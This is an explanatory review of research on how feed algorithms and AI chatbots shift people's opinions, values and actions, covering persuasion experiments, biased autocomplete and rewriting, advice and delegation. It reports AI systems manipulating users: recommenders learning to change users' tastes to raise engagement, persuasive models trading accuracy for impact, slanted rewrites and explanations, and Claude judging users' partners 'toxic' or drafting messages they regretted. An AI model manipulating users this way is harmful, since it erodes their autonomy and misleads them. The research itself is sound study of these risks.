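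Re-ranking posts changed affective polarisation, but switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not. Switching between X's two feeds changes many things at once, and some of them may offset each other. The extension changed little except the number of hostile posts, which it cut by 91% in one group. A controller who wants to make people like or dislike their opponents would therefore have more effect by targeting particular posts than by choosing between the two standard feeds.

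Participants who saw fewer hostile posts on X liked and reposted slightly less, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. If a larger study also found no clear drop in engagement, platforms would have less of an excuse for leaving hostile posts at the top of the feed.

### The incentive to change what users want

Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), examine a recommender system's incentive to change its users' tastes when it maximises long-run engagement. Developers usually train such systems with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different actions and repeats those that earn more long-term reward.

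Suppose an algorithm shows a woman 100 posts a week. If they are about gardening, she clicks on 30 every week. If they are about political scandals, she clicks on 20 in the first week, but exposure increases her interest, so she clicks on 5 more each week until she reaches 50. An algorithm that maximizes clicks over the coming week will show her gardening. Over ten weeks, however, gardening gets 300 clicks and scandals get 395, so an algorithm trained to maximize the ten-week total will show her scandals, although she started out preferring gardening. This can happen even if nobody instructs the algorithm to change her tastes and it has no representation of them.

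Carroll and colleagues propose predicting such shifts before a platform releases an algorithm, and penalising it for any outside the range its designers consider safe. In simulations, the penalty kept users' preferences closer to that range. But these users were artificial, and the method depends on an assumption about how people choose, because preferences can't be observed directly.

None of the experiments on X or Meta's platforms tested whether an algorithm had learned to change users so that they engage more later. X's formula scores a post by how the user is likely to react to it now, which should limit the incentive to change users. But those reactions include following the author, so the formula can favour posts that alter the user's future feed.

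Companies may also create the incentive themselves. They routinely test new versions of an algorithm on some users and keep the ones that bring people back. If a version did this by making people more interested in political fights, the company might adopt it without knowing why it worked.

Switching on X's algorithm increased engagement and changed both the accounts people followed and their opinions. The argument holds only if the change in people caused some of the extra engagement, and the experiment could not distinguish this from the simpler possibility that the posts were more entertaining. A direct test would randomly assign real users to an algorithm trained on the next click or to one trained on months of clicks, then check whether the second group's tastes had become easier to satisfy.

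## How AI systems persuade in conversation

A chatbot writes its own arguments and can answer a user's objections as they come up, whereas a feed algorithm can only choose among posts that other people have written. Whoever writes the chatbot's system prompt can tell it which side to argue for. Researchers have given chatbots such instructions and measured how much the chatbots changed people's opinions.

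### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as that the government should cap rents, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants, chosen at random, then talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement, while the rest have a control conversation about a nonpolitical topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

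The control conversation matters because people often change their answers when they are asked the same question twice. Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, and the persuaded group ends at 56 while the control group ends at 46. The effect of persuasion is the persuaded group's 11-point rise minus the control group's 1-point rise, or 10 points.

In the largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points. The back and forth accounted for part of this effect, since a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by 9 points and a single 200-word message from the same model moved it by 6.

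### Training matters more than size

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what each contributed:

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Training to persuade, for models with published weights | 2.3 |
| Training to persuade, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
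| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

In the persuasion training, a second model learned from earlier conversations which replies tended to change people's minds, and the chatbot then sent the replies that this model rated highest. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of prompt raised it by up to 27%.

The gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o is surprising because OpenAI was presumably trying to make a better assistant, not a more persuasive one. By the study's estimate, a model of the same kind would need over a hundred times as much computing power to become that much more persuasive through size alone. A company could therefore make its chatbot much more persuasive without meaning to.

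Information about the user made little difference to how persuasive the model was, even when it included the person's starting opinion, reasons, age and party. This eases the fear of propaganda tailored to each voter, which became a public worry after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's work in 2016. But it also means a controller can persuade people without knowing anything about them.

A model small enough to run on a laptop, once trained to persuade, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuading people therefore does not require control of the best model. A political party or government with a modest budget could build its own persuasive model and ignore the limits that large developers place on theirs.

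However, the second model, which chose the small model's replies, was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model had a large one's help. The newer GPT-4o was also about 3 points more persuasive than the older version that the small model matched. Even so, the large companies' main advantage is probably their huge audience. An outsider with an equally persuasive model would first have to find people willing to talk to it.

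### A contest with expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set several leading models against people with a talent for persuasion. Participants typed messages to a partner and did not know whether it was a human or an AI. These were the results on political attitudes:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
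|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research on them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. After they lost to an AI, 43 of them came back for coaching. They practised against the same AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims but were not clearly more persuasive.

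The AI's big advantage was speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.6 points.

So the AI's individual arguments were probably no better than a debater's. The AI still has an advantage in ordinary use, where nobody slows chatbots down. But people speak much faster than they type, so the debaters might have done better in a spoken conversation, which the study did not test.

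### The quantity of information

A slower AI with shorter messages also makes fewer factual claims. In the contest with the experts, the number fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. In the *Science* study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

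This is strong evidence, but the limits on the AI also made people enjoy the slower conversations less and feel less understood, although their opinion of the AI's arguments fell more.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that telling a model to rely on facts and evidence does not always make it more persuasive. They gave seven newer models the same instruction used in the *Science* study. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect. Across almost 4,800 conversations, chatbots that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others.

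One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues used only two issues, the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants, and many Americans have already heard the main facts about both. The *Science* study covered hundreds of issues, many of them presumably unfamiliar. In the contest with experts, the AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue. The amount of information therefore seems to matter most when the information is new to the listener.

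The role of information in these conversations suggests that they mainly changed attitudes rather than values. A man who learns from a chatbot that rent caps reduced building in another city may come to oppose the caps without caring any less about poor tenants.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were less persuasive when told to connect an issue with the user's moral values than when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. But the researchers measured people's opinions on the issue, not how they ranked their values. A chatbot that always talked about builders and never about tenants might, over time, also affect which group a person puts first.

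### Persuasion and accuracy

Fact-checking rated 81% of the chatbots' claims in the *Science* study as more true than false, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions told it to rely on facts, compared with 78% when they did not. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinion by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. They also estimate that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

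False claims do not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model making so many claims may run out of solid facts and turn to weaker ones.

People were also bad at noticing false information. In the contest with experts, the share of a partner's information that was false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the partner had lied. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. This challenges Hugo Mercier's view that people check what they hear before accepting it. He could reply that they check it against what they already know, and that few people know the relevant figures on British policy.

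A controller can also mislead with arguments made only of accurate claims. David Rand, a senior author of the *Science* study, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that such arguments "can still mislead by omission".

### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Voters' preferences between candidates are harder to change than their opinions on policy. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 citizens exchange messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Nature*, 2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate than among those who already leaned toward the candidate.

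The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed the candidates' personalities. Those that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, in the United States and in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025).

Lin and colleagues found effects of more than 10 points in conversations about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. This matches Kalla and Broockman's finding that referendums also left more room for persuasion in ordinary campaigns. Two or three points is still a lot for a short conversation in a presidential race, since political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

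Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. They measured the percentage of people who supported a policy afterwards, rather than points on a scale. A video advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that their state charges residents, while conversations with chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. The videos lasted less than a minute, so some of the difference may reflect the extra time people spent on the subject. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using an older model, found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion.

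In the second experiment, in November 2025, chatbots argued against each participant's existing view. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 16.7% of people and Grok 4 shifted 10.7%, with OpenAI's and Google's models in between. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four, although Elon Musk has tried harder than most owners to change what his chatbot says about politics. The companies have since replaced all four models.

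In the first experiment, every chatbot argued for its assigned side in every conversation, despite the developers' safeguards. In the second, Claude once presented both sides instead. A customer who writes the system prompt therefore hardly needs the developer's cooperation, at least for ordinary political persuasion.

### From attitudes to actions

People can agree with a chatbot without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. Talking with a chatbot that tried to persuade them increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage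 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

A chatbot's effect on attitudes was a poor guide to its effect on signatures. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Giving people information about the issue was one of the best ways to change their attitudes, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures, at 16.2 points. A chatbot that was free to mix all the strategies produced the largest, at 23.7 points.

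These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individuals, so they don't show whether the people whose opinions changed most were also the most likely to sign. The experiments compared only a few versions, and in the second experiment all of them increased signatures by fairly similar amounts, so a modest correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. But the same pattern appeared in both experiments, which makes it risky to predict people's actions from studies of their stated opinions.

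The explanation may be that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already did. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs to be replicated. If the result holds, the chatbot got many people to sign without changing their values or attitudes. For example, a woman who had long opposed nuclear weapons might have signed because the chatbot asked her to.

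Broadcasters had similar success in getting sympathisers to act. This may be enough for a controller who wants votes or money, because a campaign can win by mobilising its existing supporters.

AI was also better than professionals at raising money. In the contest with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a control conversation, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence. When researchers offered the same participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

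### Moral judgements

Moral views should be harder to change than views on rent or college fees. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) notes that people often judge by intuition, so a good argument may not change their judgement. It proposes counting a change in someone's moral outlook as real only if it outlasts the conversation and affects their decisions on real issues.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, claim to have found changes that lasted two weeks. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight misdeeds from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four conversations it tried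 to change their judgement of the misdeed, and in the other four it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

If a participant's first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, it argued for strictness. These were the average ratings of the people who returned after two weeks:

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
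| More lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

In both rows, the ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, which can happen without any persuasion. A student who normally rates the teacher's conduct at 7 may give it an 8 because she is in a bad mood that day, and she will probably give a lower rating when someone asks again. Likewise, unusually low ratings tend to rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Because the chatbot always pushed in the same direction as this drift, its effect is hard to separate from the drift.

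The main comparison with the neutral conversations does not solve the problem, because it averages all the ratings from those conversations. High ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out, so the average can stay at about 5.4 while many individual ratings change.

Teng and colleagues address this in a supplementary test, where they separately analyze the control ratings that started above 5 and those that started below. The ratings the chatbot had argued about had clearly changed just after the conversation, but neither group of control ratings had. The immediate effect is therefore probably not just drift.

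The two-week result is much weaker. Over those two weeks, the high control ratings fell too, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them shrank. Teng and colleagues take this as proof that the persuasion lasted. To show that, they would need to show that a gap remained at the end, but they do not report a comparison of each set's first ratings with its ratings two weeks later. The study is also very small, especially for the stricter judgements.

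Even the immediate effect might not be due to the chatbot's arguments. Participants in the control conversations talked about pets, so they spent five minutes less thinking about the misdeed. Thinking about a misdeed for that long, such as a manager's nepotism, may be enough to make people see two sides to it. A better control would have been a chatbot that discussed the misdeed without favouring either side.

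The study's title refers to moral values, but a rating of one manager's conduct is an attitude. The chatbot raised considerations such as pressure on the wrongdoer or harm to other people, which could change how a participant saw the case without changing how they ranked fairness and family loyalty. A change in values would probably also have changed which punishments people wanted and how they rated misdeeds they had not discussed. Their views on punishment changed little and inconsistently. Their ratings of the other misdeeds were stable on average, but this proves little because the chatbot had pushed the same person towards leniency in some cases and strictness in others, so the effects could have cancelled out.

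### How long the changes last

In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with voters, about a third did. The longest follow-up was in the contest with experts. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

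Most of the change seems to disappear early, but a small part lasts. If the AI's effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, less than 0.2 points would have been left after five months. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and the remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Still, the lasting change makes it unlikely that people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

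A change that mostly disappears within a year does not look like a change in values. These experiments all tested one conversation, or a few on different subjects, so nobody knows whether what remains of each change would add up if a person talked to the same slanted chatbot every week.

### Warning people

One simple defence is to tell people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this on 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short note saying that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The note roughly halved how much the conversation changed their opinions.

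As in Teng and colleagues' study, the chatbot mostly argued against people's first answers, so some of the change would have happened even without its arguments. The result still holds, because this drift would have been the same with and without the note. If some of the change was drift, the note must have removed more than half of the change that the chatbot's arguments caused.

The result is some evidence that manipulation depends on being hidden, but about half of the change remained when people knew what the chatbot might be doing. What people know also seems to matter, since earlier research found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. This may be because a label reveals the message's source but not its purpose.

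One of the 15 topics in the second experiment was closer to a value than most: whether the country would have fewer problems if people put more emphasis on traditional family ties. The warning's effect did not clearly differ between topics, but only about 80 people discussed each one, too few to show whether such a conviction is harder to change than a view on policy.

Some participants in that experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. This protected them no better than the general warning did, so a platform could warn its users without knowing what an operator wrote in the system prompt.

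## How AI systems influence people without being told to persuade

Most people who open a chatbot want help with a task, such as writing an email, summarizing an article or weighing a job offer. Nobody has told the system to change their minds, but it may still have a latent bias from its training or from an instruction written for another purpose. Users also have less reason to look for a slant in this kind of help than in an argument.

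### Suggestions while writing

Autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a person's sentence, is already part of Gmail, Google Docs and social media, as the researcher Sterling Williams-Ceci points out in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The writer only wants to save some typing, but the suggested ending can favor one view, and the writer never sees the endings that the program could have suggested instead.

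*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

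*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this to political questions in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on subjects such as whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from a model that the researchers had told to favour one side. When one participant began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view," the assistant suggested adding that it should be illegal because the Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

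Participants then rated their own position from 1 to 5. Those who had used the assistant were almost half a point closer to its side than those who had not, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward the assistant's side. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

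The assistant also influenced participants more than the same suggestions did when shown as fixed text. One likely reason is that people tend to adjust their opinions to match what they have written. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the opinions of participants who rejected every suggestion also shifted. Perhaps the suggestions still influenced them because they had to think about each argument to reject it.

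The researchers deliberately slanted the assistant in one direction on each issue. An unaltered product would probably lean less, so the half-point effect is not an estimate of Gmail's effect on its users. The experiments do show that an operator could change attitudes by slanting an autocomplete program, and that most users would not notice.

### Why warnings failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the assistant's influence, although both methods had protected people against misinformation in earlier research. By contrast, Orchinik and Rand gave people a short note before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, and this roughly halved the chatbot's effect.

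A difference between the two situations may explain this. A chatbot that argues for rent caps is visibly on one side, so a forewarned user knows which claims to discount. An autocomplete suggestion appears as a possible continuation of the writer's own sentence. A writer who has heard that the assistant is biased, but finds each suggestion reasonable, has nothing obvious to correct for. However, the warnings also differed in wording, so a proper test would give people the same warning in both situations.

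Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete study, writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help. Unlike a disclaimer, this at least lets him compare what he thought before with what he thinks afterward.

### Rewriting a post

A user may also write a whole post and ask an AI system to improve it, expecting better prose and the same opinion. LinkedIn offered this feature for more than two years before discontinuing it.

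In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models change the opinion expressed in a text when they rewrite it. The researchers, from Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, told nine models to rewrite human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics while preserving each writer's voice and meaning. A set of text classifiers scored each original and rewritten text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers defined bias as the rewritten text's score minus the original's.

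The models tended to move posts on both sides of a topic in the same direction. If they had only made every post clearer, a supportive post might have moved from 0.80 to 0.85 and a critical one from 0.20 to 0.15, and these changes would have cancelled out. The main analysis left out any rewritten post that had switched sides, because its writer would probably notice and refuse to publish it. The bias therefore appeared in posts that a user might well accept.

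Some of this influence may come from a habit of positive wording. In one collection of tweets, Google's Gemma made posts more favourable to feminism and Hillary Clinton, but also to Donald Trump. Positive wording cannot explain everything, because the models also shifted posts against atheism and the death penalty, according to the study's announcement, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026).

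Asking a model for its opinion would not reliably reveal how it changes the views in posts it rewrites, since the correlation between the two was only 0.41. For example, the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism when asked, but made other people's posts more hostile to it when rewriting them.

Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test whether real readers changed their minds. They used a mathematical model in which people repeatedly average the opinion they started with, which has weight λ, and the opinions they see from others after an AI system has rewritten them. The rewriting keeps a share m of each opinion and pulls the rest towards a fixed point. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, then

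long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ at 0.2 and m at 0.9, the multiplier is about 2.9, so a bias of 0.02 would eventually shift average opinion by almost 0.06. Raising λ to 0.6 lowers the multiplier to about 0.6, so the network weakens the bias. In simulations on a map of real Twitter accounts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Whether AI rewriting has such an effect outside a simulation depends largely on how stubborn people are, which the researchers had to assume.

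### Explaining a post

X users can press a button to have Grok explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature from the prompt that X publishes and used it on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. They ran it five times on each post, and Grok wrote three sentences of context each time, for a total of 1,170 sentences.

When a post favoured abortion rights, 35% of the sentences supported its position and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, more than half of the sentences supported its position and only 4% opposed it. The researchers then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. The imbalance came mainly from a guideline that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, they found no clear bias either way.

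That guideline does not mention abortion. X may have intended the effect, or it may have written a general instruction without checking how it affected each topic. A user would struggle to notice the imbalance, since every sentence might be accurate and the pattern only appears across many posts. However, the sample was small, and the researchers relied on another language model to judge which side each sentence supported.

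### Summaries of history

Someone who asks a chatbot about a famous strike wants facts and usually doesn't know enough to notice what the answer leaves out. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, measured the effect of such answers on 1,912 Americans. Each participant read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and about student protests in 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments.

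The summaries came either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o. In its default version, the model had instructions to write as a historian and teacher. In two others, the researchers gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate:

| Summary | Average opinion, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) |
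|---|---|
| GPT-4o with conservative opinions | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o by default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o with liberal opinions | 3.67 |

The default summaries moved readers 0.1 points in the liberal direction compared with Wikipedia, about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. The 0.1-point shift would be 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas chatbots instructed to persuade typically moved opinion by about 9 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' largest study.

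Even this small effect is uncertain. When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives, they found no clear effect of the default summaries in any group, and a further test moderately supported there being no effect. Wikipedia may also be slanted, so the experiment measures how GPT-4o differs from Wikipedia but can't show how far it is from neutral. Both events were left-wing protests, although GPT-4o also tended to frame other events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests.

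One of the researchers, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, calls the effects modest but says they could compound in someone who often asks chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the study did not test it, because participants read only two summaries and answered straight away.

AI summaries can be biased in nonpolitical ways. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* found that most of the models tested consistently stated scientific findings more broadly than the original papers did. For example, a model might summarize a trial in which a drug helped some middle-aged men by saying that the drug works. Someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice the difference.

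### Advice on a dilemma

People who ask for advice often defer to it. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or happy, then saw the answer of an AI system that the researchers had biased. When its answer differed from theirs, they changed theirs about a third of the time.

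An adviser can also influence someone without giving an answer, by choosing what to talk about. A woman with a better-paid job offer in another city may ask a chatbot what she should consider. If it says more about her career than about her partner, it favours one side while appearing to leave the decision to her.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested whether such conversations affect people's values as well as their attitudes. Two hundred Americans read three real dilemmas from people seeking advice. One concerned a job offer like the woman's. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants filled in part of Schwartz's questionnaire on values.

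Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three quarters of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to about ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think, without recommending anything or advocating any value. The other participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The main measure was

personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (C + T)/2

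Here O is openness to change, E is self-enhancement (the wish for achievement and power), C is conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and T is self-transcendence (care for other people and nature). The person rates values from 1 to 6, and each letter stands for their average rating for that group of values relative to their average for all the values. A positive result means the person puts personal concerns first.

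Compared with reading the fixed text, talking to ChatGPT raised personal focus by 0.43 points, Claude by 0.38 and Gemini by 0.31. Self-enhancement accounted for most of the change. By the third dilemma, which participants worked through without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. How much people liked the chatbot did not predict how much their priorities changed.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift reflects the individualistic Western values that other researchers have found in language models. The agreement between the three systems is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not test it. People who talked to a chatbot also spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma and had to take an active part. Thinking harder about somebody's career might make achievement seem more important, no matter who they talked to. A comparison with human advisers, or with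 a model instructed to dwell on family and community, would help separate these explanations.

A change that fades within a single session, usually about half an hour, is too brief to count as a change in values. It is a change in which values people have in mind when they make a judgement. This could still matter if someone resigns or signs a lease before the effect fades. But the researchers did not score which option participants recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift changed any advice.

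### Predictions

A student might ask a chatbot whether she is likely to finish a physics degree. Whoever runs the chatbot influences what it predicts and how it words the answer, and she may take the prediction as a fact about herself rather than as advice she could refuse.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied the effect of believing that an AI can predict one's choices. They ran four studies with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only it, and nothing if the system had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking box B alone.

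In the second, larger study of this choice, about 15% of people took only box B when they believed a random process had filled it, compared with 42% to 45% when they believed an AI had predicted their choice. Across both studies, the AI's supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the certain dollar by 3.39. There was no real prediction, and participants had received no information about the system's accuracy.

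Giving up the dollar can be reasonable for someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability p, such a person expects 3p dollars from box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from both boxes, so taking only box B is better only if p is above two thirds. On average, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62%, and those who took only box B had similar beliefs to those who took both. Many who took only box B therefore seem to have given the AI's prediction more weight than their own estimate of its accuracy justified.

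In another of the studies, people made the choice five times and saw the results. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, more of them did so over time, which made its predictions more accurate. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that box B was always empty in this group, so people learned that taking it alone earned them nothing. More surprisingly, 31% still took only box B in the last round, after the AI had repeatedly been wrong about them.

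Human experts can influence people in the same way. In imagined situations such as a job interview, 37% of choices followed the same pattern when a human expert had made a prediction, compared with 27% when an AI had and 11% without a prediction. The experiments show that a system can change what people do by changing what they think their options are. They provide little evidence about values, since participants presumably wanted more money in every condition.

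### Delegated decisions

Some users go beyond asking for help and let the system decide. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Someone who asks a chatbot about pension funds would be delegating if they then invested in the fund it named without looking at any others.

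One argument is that delegating tasks to AI passes its developers' values on to users. A model's answers reflect assumptions about what counts as a reasonable action or a good outcome, and these come from its training and its developer's decisions. Users who take the answers as neutral information bring those assumptions into their own decisions without knowing it. Because a few companies supply most of the models, the same assumptions could influence the decisions of millions of people.

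There is good evidence that models have such leanings and can change people's stated positions, but much less evidence that people delegate important decisions to them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies of people consulting AI about health, law or money measure what people intend or report, and that nobody yet knows how often people really delegate. It is a conjecture that users absorb a developer's values in this way and that this changes a whole population. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also point out that AI advice can give people access to expertise they could not otherwise afford.

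Delegating a task to an AI can serve its developer's values even if the user's values stay the same. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write to his landlord about a broken boiler, and it writes a conciliatory letter because its developer trained it to avoid conflict. If he sends it without much thought, the landlord receives a milder letter than the tenant would have written, even though the tenant ranks fairness and politeness as he did before. He might come to prefer the milder approach if it works, or if his neighbours start sending similar letters, but establishing that would take a separate study.

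### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such dependence in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They describe three possible problems: a person may hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't true to their own values, or act against those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

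Because a person's real values rarely appear in a conversation, the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, this meant that the user handed moral questions to Claude. A severe case might include a statement such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". The rates of severe potential come from Anthropic's own summary of the research, and the last column also counts moderate cases in which the conversation contained signs of actual harm:

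| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 conversation in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. Although severe potential for distorted value judgements is rare, a service with 100 million conversations a day would see it in about 48,000 of them.

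In the moderate and severe cases involving value judgements, users nearly always asked Claude for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?" Claude called some users' partners "toxic" or "manipulative", and users rarely objected. In the cases involving actions, Claude often wrote complete messages to lovers or relatives. Some users sent these messages and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

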